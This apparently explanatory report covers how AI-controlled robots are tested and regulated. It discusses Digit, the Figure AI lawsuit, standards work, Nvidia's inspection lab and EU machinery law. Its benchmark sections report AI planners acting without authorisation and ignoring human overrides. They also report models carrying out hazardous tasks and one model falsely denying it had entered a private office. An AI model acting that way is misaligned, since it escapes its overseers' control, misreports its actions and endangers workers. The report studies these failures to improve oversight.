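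Agility Robotics tests its Digit robot in-house, and an outside laboratory has examined it at one customer's warehouse. Agility's *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a field evaluation by a laboratory that OSHA recognises for product testing. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* dates the evaluation to November 2025. Such evaluations cover mechanical hazards, electric shock and interaction with people at the site. Agility calls Digit "regulatory-approved" on this basis, which overstates the result because OSHA's recognition of the laboratory is not approval of the robot. Agility also notes that the result applies only to the site evaluated.

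Staff at the site can stop Digit with a control pendant, and its onboard safety controller can stop it without them. Digit also makes a controlled stop if it loses communication. The barrier matters more than any of these measures because it still works if the robot falls.

But barriers are expensive. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with its own plexiglass walls. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which is designed to work without barriers. It uses AI and additional sensors to recognise people, stops or sits down to avoid a collision, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), so a fall would release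 nearly twice as much energy as the fall in the example. Selected customers should get it in the first half of 2027, and general sales should start at the end of that year.

A learned model that overlooks a worker does no harm while the robot is behind plexiglass. Without that barrier, the robot must recognise the worker before it can make a protective stop, so the model performs part of the safety function. Digit 5 also has a separate safety controller, but it can react only to people the sensors have detected.

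Agility's operating record can't show whether this is safe enough. Digit had logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites by September 2026. Even if there were no dangerous failures in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 4.6 dangerous failures per 100,000 hours, which meets only performance level a, the lowest. Those hours also came from earlier models that were separated from people by a barrier.

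Agility plans some protection that doesn't depend on the robot's own sensors. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies a pendant that stops a robot immediately and external systems that monitor the area around it. External cameras could detect a worker hidden from Digit behind a shelf. Like the earlier external controller, they would also add another communication link that can fail.

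### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, a Californian company, develops both the AI and the body of its humanoids. In November 2025 it announced that its Figure 02 robots had completed an 11-month deployment on an assembly line at a BMW plant in the United States. The company says they helped produce more than 30,000 cars. The same month, its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company for wrongful dismissal.

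Gruendel filed the complaint on 21 November in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct safety complaints, and that the company had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

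According to Futurism, Gruendel says that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force twenty times the threshold of pain. According to a legal commentary by DDG, the measured forces were far above those needed to fracture an adult skull. Gruendel also says that, in a separate incident, a robot left a deep dent in a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee.

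Other allegations concern whether anyone could prevent the robot from injuring someone. Gruendel says Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists further claims from the complaint: that the company dropped certification of the emergency stop, that it removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance, and that employees stood near robots without the required barriers or training. Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop. He also says the chief engineer gutted a safety roadmap that investors had seen before they invested.

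A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would disprove his allegations in court. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since then.

If Gruendel ran the tests he describes, test data exist and it should be possible to check the impact figures. Whether the robots at BMW were dangerous to workers there depends on the barriers, speeds and tasks at the plant, so the figures alone would not show that they were. The case does show a weakness in leaving tests to the company that sells the robot. A safety engineer can measure a hazard correctly and still have no power to delay the product, and the customer may never see the measurements. An outside laboratory has less to lose from an unwelcome result, though the manufacturer usually pays it.

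### The missing standard

Customers have no suitable international standard for checking the safety of a humanoid robot. *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice of a proposed new standard from the British standards body BSI, describes the gaps in existing ones. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people but does not apply to industrial settings. IEEE (2025), an international engineering association, likewise found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without control.

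ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap for robots with legs, wheels or other means of moving that need control to stay upright. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover humanoids in shops or homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, which could include those that people steer remotely while the AI is still learning the job. The standard covers the robot itself, and a second part will cover integrating it into a workplace.

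Work on the standard is still at an early stage. A working draft had completed its comment period by 21 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft to its members for consultation. A public enquiry and a vote by national standards bodies still have to follow. The anonymous website Humanoid Liability forecasts publication in 2027, while New Market Pitch's estimate of three to four years points to 2029 or 2030. Neither estimate is an official timetable. If the later one is right, robots like Digit 5 could be working without barriers for two years or more before the standard exists.

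Working Group 12 of ISO's robotics committee is writing the standard. National standards bodies nominate the group's experts, many of whom work for companies that will have to meet it. Agility says it contributes to the group and leads projects there and in a parallel American group. Its engineers know from experience how humanoids fall, which few outsiders do, but they also have an interest in rules that Digit can meet.

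ISO committees debate drafts in private, so it is hard to know where members disagree about how strict the standards should be. Published proposals differ on how much to trust learned software. Synapticon (2026), a German supplier of motor controls, includes limits on "non-deterministic decisions" in its safety concept, along with guided falling and safety zones that account for a predicted fall. Agility wants standards to allow AI in safety functions if manufacturers measure how often it fails, detect failures in use and watch for a decline in performance. The research on learned stops goes further and would let a model choose the emergency manoeuvre.

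A strict standard could require every humanoid to reach a resting position that needs no power, even if its main computer fails. Keeping its balance under power would then not be enough as a robot's only response to a fault. Meeting this standard might require a second computer and more battery reserve, and the added weight would make a fall worse. A lenient standard could accept any stop that the manufacturer has shown to work in tests. The strict standard seems preferable where a falling robot could hit people, and unnecessary where the robot works behind a barrier that can withstand the fall.

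### China's plan for compulsory rules

China is developing standards on a larger scale. In August 2026 its industry ministry, MIIT, published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, covering tests, interfaces, applications and safety. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the plan includes methods for grading humanoids' abilities and a system of unique identifiers. The ministry had counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models by July, over half the world total. It wants the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026.

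On 2 December, MIIT proposed nine mandatory national standards in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), including standards for the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoids. The public comment period, from 3 to 9 December, concerns whether to start work on the standards, so manufacturers have no new requirements to meet yet.

*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the planned ethics standard in most detail. The standard would set out the duties of those who develop, produce, operate, supervise and recycle humanoids, and each robot would have a code that nobody can alter. After an accident, investigators could use such a code to find out which robot was involved and who was responsible for it. The Chinese ethics standard is also meant for robots that care for children and older people at home, whereas ISO's draft covers only industrial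 workplaces.

China's compulsory standards could give buyers firmer protection than ISO's voluntary ones, but only if they address the right hazard. The mechanical safety standard will have to specify what a humanoid must do when it loses power, and engineers have not agreed on this. Requiring one method too early could exclude a better one, but if the standard leaves the method open, inspectors will need to be able to judge the method each manufacturer chooses.

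### A supplier that inspects its customers

In June 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched Halos for Robotics, a package of computers, software and inspection services for robot safety. Agility was the first company to adopt parts of it. Its Digit 5 robot uses Nvidia's IGX Thor computer to detect people, and Agility will submit the robot's safety software, AI components and protection against cyberattacks to Nvidia's inspection lab.

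The lab reviews designs and documents to check whether a customer has followed Nvidia's safety manuals and integration requirements, and the standards behind them. It then issues a report and a certificate. Nvidia's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* states that final certification of the product by an outside agency is a separate step.

Nvidia has a conflict of interest because it sells the computer, works with Agility on how to use it, and inspects the result. A customer that fails the inspection may delay its product and buy fewer computers, or switch to a competitor. Nvidia also wrote many of the requirements, so its inspectors could miss a mistake in its own manual. *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025), issued by the American accreditation board ANAB, classes the lab as a "Type C (second party)" body, whereas a third party would be Type A. Cenosco, a maker of inspection software, describes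 a Type C body as part of a larger organisation, with safeguards that separate inspection from its other activities.

Nvidia's defenders point to those safeguards. ANAB (2026) says it verified that the lab meets international requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality. Laurie Locascio, who heads ANAB's parent organisation, also vouches for the lab's impartiality in Nvidia's launch announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). Six certification bodies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the lab as part of their own process, and TÜV Rheinland is inspecting Nvidia's robot computer and software. Another argument is practical: Nvidia's engineers know better than anyone how a customer can misuse their computer, and an early review can find the error before an outside body sees the robot.

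This defence works well for a narrow question, such as whether Agility has connected the computer correctly and enabled its fault checks. It is weaker if a certification body relies on Nvidia's report instead of re-examining the same point, because the outside check is then less independent than it looks. A review of documents also cannot establish how far Digit travels before it stops, or how often it misses a worker kneeling behind a pallet. Someone has to test the robot for these on a factory floor, with the loads it will carry and the software it will run.

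## Experiments on AI models that command robots: what a developer can test in advance

A developer can use written questions, videos or a simulator to test which actions its AI model chooses, long before anyone tests a robot on a factory floor.

### From an instruction to a motor command

A general AI model can do several jobs in a robot. *open questions in physical ai safety* lists recognising objects, planning a task, and converting images and instructions directly into movement. Google DeepMind divides the work between two models (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes in instructions and video and breaks a job into steps. Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and a short instruction into motor commands.

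The planner calls robot functions that engineers have declared as tools, such as "navigate" or "grasp", according to Hansen and Xu (2026) in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. It doesn't move the motors itself. If a worker asks the robot to clear a bench, the planner might call the navigation tool, pass the VLA the instruction "pick up the bottle", and watch the video to judge when that step is done.

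A VLA may issue commands in short bursts. In *CLIFT* (2026), an experiment with a DeepMind model on a small humanoid, the VLA issues commands for the next 1.6 seconds and plans again only after the robot has carried them out, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 2.6 metres in that time. The planner can also be slow. The streaming version of ER 2 accepts one image per second, according to *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software vendor's review of DeepMind's figures. Neither model should be the only means of detecting a worker who steps in front of the robot.

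### Harmful plans that the motors carry out well

A robot told to clear a bench might set a bottle of solvent on a hotplate. Its motors would work perfectly, but the plan would be dangerous. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful words can lead to a hazardous action, and that text filters do not check whether a movement is physically safe.

Models that command robots also carry out plainly dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, an experiment in which researchers asked three AI models to perform five hazardous tasks with real two-armed robots. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Not all of the other trials ended in harm, since a robot can also fail at a dangerous task through clumsiness.

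Training explains part of this. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests twelve planners and five VLAs on household hazards. Developers had fine-tuned the VLAs to output only actions, using data that contained no refusals, so these models have no way to object. The experimenters therefore had to count inaction as refusal, although a robot may also do nothing because it is confused. For a robot to refuse a dangerous instruction, the planner or another check has to reject it before it reaches the VLA.

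### EmbodiedGovBench: does the robot stay under control?

Researchers usually score a robot by how often it completes its task. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing systems) that scores whether people keep control of the robot while it works. Its seven dimensions are unauthorised actions, behaviour when sensors or connections degrade, recovery from failures, whether rules still hold in a new setting, software upgrades, human override, and the completeness of the records.

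In one worked example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug that it can't see. It isn't allowed to open the cabinet without a supervisor's approval. One planner opens the cabinet anyway and finds the mug. Another asks for approval, gets it after 1.2 seconds and then opens the cabinet. Both complete the task, but the planner that broke the rule scores 0.58 for staying within its authority, while the one that asked scores 1.

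The experiment consisted of 125 scenarios in a household simulator, 25 for each of five dimensions. Each task began normally before the simulator introduced a disturbance, such as a tighter rule, a failed grasp, a new software version or a human request to stop. A program compared the robot's log with the correct response, which it derived from a table of permissions. In about a fifth of the scenarios no action satisfied every rule, so even a careful planner could not get a perfect score.

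Qin and colleagues compared a plain planner designed only for task success, the same planner with a filter that checks permissions and software versions, and simplified imitations of two published designs. One imitation scores each possible action by feasibility, and the other writes program code to control the robot. The researchers tested no commercial model.

| | Task success only | Feasibility scoring | Code-writing | Plain planner with filter |
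|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 90% | 90% | 88% | 70% |
| Share of actions that were unauthorised | 34% | 5% | 34% | 0% |
| Software upgrades detected | 40% | 68% | 40% | 100% |
| Human overrides detected | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Human overrides obeyed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Overall score (maximum 1) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The main finding is that a developer can tell almost nothing about human control of a robot from its task success. Three planners completed about nine tasks in ten, but none of them obeyed a human even half the time. The filter lowered task success by 20 percentage points, but part of that drop is correct behaviour, because a robot that obeys a request to stop often won't finish its task. In the override scenarios, the planner with the filter completed only 52% of the tasks.

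An integrator should read the separate scores and ignore the overall score, which is a plain average of the scores for authority, recovery, change and accountability. A planner that ignored every human request still scored 0.72 overall, even though Qin and colleagues hold that a benchmark should penalise bad events rather than average them away. All four planners scored almost 1 for recovery because the scenarios made recovery too easy. Without that part, the plain planner's overall score would drop from 0.58 to 0.44. The two planners that never detected an override also recorded a response time of zero, which is the best possible value.

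The results also depend heavily on assumptions. The filter consults the kind of permission table that defines the right answers, so its success is not surprising. The paper gives two figures for how often the code-writing planner detects degraded conditions, 40% in the description and 88% in the results. The researchers also design robot software of the type that the benchmark rewards. They did not run the scenarios that test whether rules carry over from a simulator to a real site, which is what an integrator would most need to know.

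### ASIMOV and the Gemini Robotics models

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model understands physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which was built from real scenes and hospital injury reports and contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. The injury part tests whether a model can judge how likely and how serious an injury is in a described scene. The constraint part tests whether its answers stay within the stated limits of a particular robot body, such as its maximum force or reach. The video part tests whether it recognises a danger as it develops. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model watches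 a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last moment for intervening at 3.5 seconds.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, the leading models of 2025 all violated the constraints at least 30% of the time when they had to combine a robot's limits, physics and images. The ASIMOV-2.0 paper also found that a model's results differed between text and images, and that smaller models and models with less time to compute usually did worse. This matters because robots need answers quickly.

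In July 2026 DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how the planner supervises a VLA. It measures whether the planner blocks unsafe tool calls, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a human when it is uncertain. DeepMind published the scores in a separate safety report. A further part, on deliberate manipulation, came out in November with the newer VLA that Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

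The launch post for ER 2 compares four models on two safety tests. Utomo gives the figures:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

ER 1.6 was only about four months older than ER 2, and it did worse than two general models not built for robots. A developer can evidently fix a lot in one release. But DeepMind wrote the benchmark, trained the model and published the score, and the ASIMOV-2.0 paper describes additional training that raised results on the same tests, so some of the gain may be specific to the test.

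Even 93% is low for a safety function. Suppose every error is a missed person and a worker approaches the robot three times an hour. If the model made one judgement per visit, it would miss the worker about once every five hours, whereas performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. A real robot would make many judgements during each visit, so it could correct an early miss unless it kept making the same error, as with the grey coat.

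Hansen and Xu report that Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. On its responsible robotics page, Google DeepMind describes the same function in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The ER 2 fact sheet, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), bars safety-critical uses, including any where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read strictly, this restriction rules out many factory jobs unless something other than the model protects the workers.

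### Withdrawing permission in the middle of a task

The override scenarios in EmbodiedGovBench measure whether a planner obeys an override, but not what happens to the object in the gripper. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes a more direct test for industrial robots. Engineers write an exit plan, which lists the approved way out of each phase of a task. Then they run the task, withdraw the robot's authorisation at random moments, and compare its behaviour with the plan. They also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator (the motor or gripper), who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout.

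A robot can lose authorisation to continue a job without any fault or hazard. For example, a supervisor may cancel the job because the parts come from a faulty batch, even though the robot is working perfectly and nobody is near it. Some machines already have approved ways to end a job early, through PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, or ISA-88, a standard for batch processes. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether these cover every phase.

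Suppose a robot is carrying a 20 kg casting across a conveyor belt to a fixture on the other side, and loses its authorisation while the casting is half a metre above the belt.

| Response | What the robot does | When it works | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holds the casting above the belt | The belt stops too, and the gripper stays shut without power | The belt keeps running and tall parts hit the casting, or somebody reaches underneath |
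| Put it down | Lowers the casting onto the belt | The belt is empty and standing still | The belt carries the casting to a station that is not ready for it |
| Finish | Sets the casting in the fixture three seconds later | The fixture is free and the casting is sound | Somebody is working at the fixture, or the casting is the reason for the withdrawal |

Stopping two seconds earlier, with the casting still on its pallet, would have been right in almost every case. The exit plan therefore has to depend on the phase of the task, and the system needs a way to detect that phase. Ordinary software that reads the arm's position and the gripper's sensor would do this more reliably than ER 2, which sorted video frames into five bands of task progress with 57.4% accuracy in DeepMind's tests.

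The right exit can also change before the robot responds. If the withdrawal reaches only the planner, and the VLA has just begun a 1.6-second burst of commands, an arm moving at half a metre a second carries the casting another 0.8 metres. The casting may be over clear floor when the supervisor cancels the job but over the belt when the robot responds. Sending the withdrawal straight to the arm's controller avoids this delay. The delay is also why the time a withdrawal takes to reach the actuator is a better measure than the planner's response in a simulator.

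Random timing exposes phases nobody thought to list, but it takes many trials. If the worst moment lasts 0.2 seconds in a ten-second task, one random withdrawal has a 2% chance of hitting it. The chance of missing it n times in a row is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 150 trials. Deliberate withdrawals are also worth adding at moments engineers already consider awkward, such as when the gripper has just begun to lift.

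A developer can first run such a test in a simulator to learn whether its model follows an exit plan at all. The integrator and the employer have to supply the plan, because they know whether the belt stops when the robot does and who works at the fixture.

### From a score to a workplace

Written tests can greatly overstate how well a model will behave when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written tests but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulator. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. An investigator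 should therefore rely on the robot's sensor logs rather than the model's account.

The experimenters chose situations that would provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of what happens in homes. The same caution applies to RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) reports generally high rates of harm in all six models tested on RoboRisk, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Estimating injuries per year from such results would require knowing how often the same situations arise at work and how often a guard or an alert colleague prevents the harm.

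A simulator can also understate a model's performance. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot and 42.9% on a simulated one. It scored 74.0% when a human operator carried out its commands, presumably because people make up for vague instructions. The score depends on the planner, robot and surroundings, so an integrator who changes any of these can't assume it still holds.

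None of these experiments counted injuries at work, so for now a benchmark can show that a type of failure exists, but not how often it will hurt someone. To check whether the scores predict injuries, researchers would need accident records that name the model and its version, along with the hours worked. The national registers they have used so far barely cover learned software.

The EmbodiedGovBench code, the ASIMOV-Agentic dataset and ER 2 are all publicly available, so an integrator could repeat some tests on ER 2. DeepMind restricts its VLAs to selected partners and testers. In August 2026, Utomo found that, of five robot-AI developers, only DeepMind had published absolute success rates for each task. Figure AI had published none for its current model. Customers of the other four would have to ask for these results.

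These results are still useful to an integrator with access. If a model often misjudges distance to people, the scanner alone has to measure that distance. If the planner responds to only some overrides, the stop signal should bypass it. The integrator can also reproduce the failed scenarios with the actual camera, gripper and parts. But the integrator can't use the 97.9% figure to calculate a performance level, because that calculation needs dangerous failures per hour.

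### Testing the model or the whole installation

Developers have good reasons to test the model by itself. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), DeepMind's report on an earlier generation, describes the common-sense rules of human surroundings as innumerable. No integrator could list them all for one factory. A developer can test thousands of them without endangering anyone, and can then correct the model for every customer at once. Separate safeguards don't enforce these rules. A scanner, for example, won't stop a robot from leaving a bottle of solvent on a hotplate. DeepMind doesn't present model tests as sufficient, however. It compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover.

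Safety engineers reply that injuries come from the complete system, not the model alone. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel at an automotive engineering congress that favoured evaluating the complete system over isolated benchmarks. It gives the example of a model trained on high-resolution simulated images that fails because the real camera has a lower resolution. *ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify complete systems or determine what a given robot may do at a given site. An article from the Oxford Martin School, *AI robots can go rogue*, goes further and argues for separate safeguards, such as zones around people that robot arms cannot enter.

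These positions are largely compatible, but they differ on how much credit a good model should earn. The ASIMOV-2.0 paper predicts that closing the remaining gaps will let AI systems meet the standards used to grade safety functions. Better answers alone won't achieve this, because the grade also depends on how often the hazard occurs and whether errors repeat, and both vary by site. The safety engineers are right about final approval. Developers can reject a model on a bad score alone, but no one should remove a scanner because of a good score.

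Huang's remedy, LEASH, adds checks on the task, on each action and on each irreversible step. It reduced harm in all six models while largely preserving their success at tasks. LEASH could stop the solvent from reaching the hotplate, which a scanner can't do. But another AI model makes the checks from images of the scene and may misread the same scenes that the planner misreads, so LEASH is not a separate safeguard.

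Frequent updates make both kinds of test necessary. Google released ER 1.6 in April 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for 31 August, a month after ER 2 appeared. An integrator who had built an installation around ER 1.6 had to change the planner within that month. A developer can rerun a benchmark on the new model overnight and may find that it has become worse at something. Someone at the site still has to repeat the withdrawal tests with the casting above the belt.

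## European law on AI in machinery: outside tests for some safeguards, and rules still to come

Developers and integrators run many of their tests on a robot's AI by choice, but European Union law makes some tests compulsory and specifies who must carry them out. The rules change in several steps between December 2026 and August 2028, and are easier to follow using a single product as an example.

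The example here is a driverless forklift that moves pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. One learned model, the planner, chooses which pallet to fetch next and which route to take. Another, the detector, looks for people in the camera images and applies the brakes when it finds someone. A developer trained both models, a manufacturer built the truck and sells it under its own name, and the warehouse company is the deployer. The truck has no laser scanner, so pedestrians' safety depends on the detector.

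| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after this date | People whom the truck injures can claim for defective software |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | A notified body must assess the detector if its behaviour counts as "self-evolving" |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed uses, such as electricity and water supply | None |
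| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within machinery law | Human oversight, logs and incident reports, if the detector counts as high-risk |

Until 20 January 2027, the forklift falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006. The manufacturer does its own assessment of the truck, declares that it meets the requirements and attaches the CE marking. The directive has no special procedure for AI and was written on the assumption that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movements. Trucks already placed on the market by 20 January 2027 can stay on sale under the directive.

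### What the manufacturer has to do from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive. It keeps the basic arrangement, in which the manufacturer assesses the risks, builds the machine to meet a list of essential requirements, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration. The manufacturer must keep the file for ten years and must give an authority the source code or programming logic if the authority needs it to check the machine.

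Several new requirements concern learned software. The forklift must not act outside its defined task and the space in which it may move. Nothing it learns may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard. It must record data on its safety software's decisions, which must be kept for a year, and a log of safety software versions, which must be kept for five. It must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. This would help with updates that nobody at the site can see, since an inspector could find out that someone had installed a new detector. However, the decision data and the version log serve only to prove conformity to an authority that asks for them, and the regulation gives the warehouse's workers no right to see them.

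Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that drives itself must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles. The manufacturer's risk assessment may call for both. The machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely, stop or start it, or send it to a safe position. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not run while this function is off. It must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders. This is sensible because a supervisor looking after twenty forklifts would often notice a pedestrian too late.

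### Which safeguards need an outside test

The Machinery Regulation lists six categories of product for which a notified body must take part in the assessment. Four do not involve AI: removable drive shafts, the guards for those shafts, lifts for servicing vehicles, and portable cartridge-operated tools such as some nail guns. The fifth is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The sixth is machinery with such a system built in, but the notified body assesses only that system. It would therefore examine the forklift's detector but not its forks or battery.

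The manufacturer can choose between three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines a specimen of the design, and the manufacturer then makes sure that every later truck matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, it checks a single machine. The first procedure suits a product that stays the same. Under it, a manufacturer that retrains its detector every month might have to return to the notified body each time, because a change that could affect conformity needs further approval. Approval of the quality system probably suits such a manufacturer better, but the notified body then checks how the manufacturer tests its models and may not test every new version itself.

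The planner doesn't need an outside assessment, because planning is not a safety function. The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the planner picks a slow route, the warehouse loses time, and if it picks a route past a busy packing table, the detector is still there to stop the truck. The planner would become part of a safety function if the manufacturer relied on it to keep the truck out of pedestrian aisles, with no other protection there. Whether a model is part of a safety function depends on how the manufacturer uses it, so a developer can't settle that by barring safety-critical uses in a fact sheet, as Google DeepMind does for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

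A second list in the regulation includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers may assess these themselves, but only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to meet the law. The list applies to the detector only if someone sells it as a separate product. This leads to four possible outcomes:

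| | Detector sold separately | Detector built in by the forklift's manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as self-evolving | Notified body | Notified body, for the detector only |
| Does not count as self-evolving | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover it fully | Manufacturer assesses it alone |

The regulation treats safety software as a product, so a developer that sells its detector separately counts as a manufacturer and has all of a manufacturer's duties. A developer that only supplies a model for the forklift maker to build in does not have those duties. Identical models can therefore face different tests depending on how the developer sells them.

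Suitable standards may not arrive in time. The European Commission requested standards for AI safety features in January 2025. At the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and added that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. An industry association asked whether manufacturers would be exempt from outside assessment if the standards were late, and the Commission said they would not.

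If a manufacturer buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed, it doesn't need a second certificate just for building the detector into a truck. This saves money, but it means outsiders don't test how well the detector works on that truck. A detector that works well at chest height may miss a kneeling worker when mounted on top of a mast. The manufacturer has to identify such problems in its own risk assessment.

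### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Most of this depends on the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation doesn't define. Models that go on learning while in use clearly count. But most detectors are frozen. The developer fixes the model's parameters after training and before shipping it, so it treats the same image the same way every time.

The best evidence for what the legislators meant is in the recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that engineers have programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector can no longer learn, so it seems to meet the first condition. It is less clear that it meets the second, because it learned to recognise people from examples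 and nobody programmed it to do so.

Recital 54 suggests the opposite. It justifies the outside assessment by characteristics of these systems such as dependence on data, opacity and autonomy, all of which a frozen model has. The model in the earlier example would overlook a worker in a grey coat whether or not it was still learning, and freezing it would make the error permanent.

In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the testing company Intertek (2025) accepts that the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters. But it argues for a "capability-based" reading, which looks at more than when the learning takes place and also covers pre-trained models that adapt their behaviour during operation. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, because more products would then need an outside test. It is unclear whether the forklift's detector would count even under this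 reading, since responding differently to different images may not amount to adapting, just as a thermostat doesn't adapt by responding to different temperatures.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes itself, and the regulation elsewhere refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. But the danger comes mainly from errors that nobody can predict from the program, so the broad reading better serves the rule's purpose. The narrow reading would also let manufacturers avoid the rule easily. A firm could freeze its detector, collect images from every warehouse, retrain the model at headquarters and send out a new version each month. The trucks' behaviour would then evolve much as if they were learning on site, but the rule would not cover them because no truck would change itself.

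The Commission is preparing a guide that should help. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports on its news page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The draft on AI safety functions was not among them, because the editorial group had not fully agreed on it in October. The guide won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A manufacturer that wants to sell the forklift in January 2027 therefore has to decide for itself how to read the law. If it assesses the detector alone and an authority later takes the broad view, its trucks will lack a compulsory assessment.

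### When a software change makes the warehouse a manufacturer

After the sale, the warehouse takes on all the manufacturer's duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to the machine. The modification can be physical or digital, so a software change can count. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary. To meet this last condition, the protection needed must be either a guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety controls, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

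If the forklift drives at 2 metres a second and a person walks towards it at 1.6, the gap between them closes at 3.6 metres a second. A new detector that takes 0.3 seconds longer to react therefore needs almost 1.1 metres more distance. The table shows how the definition would probably apply to this change and three others.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
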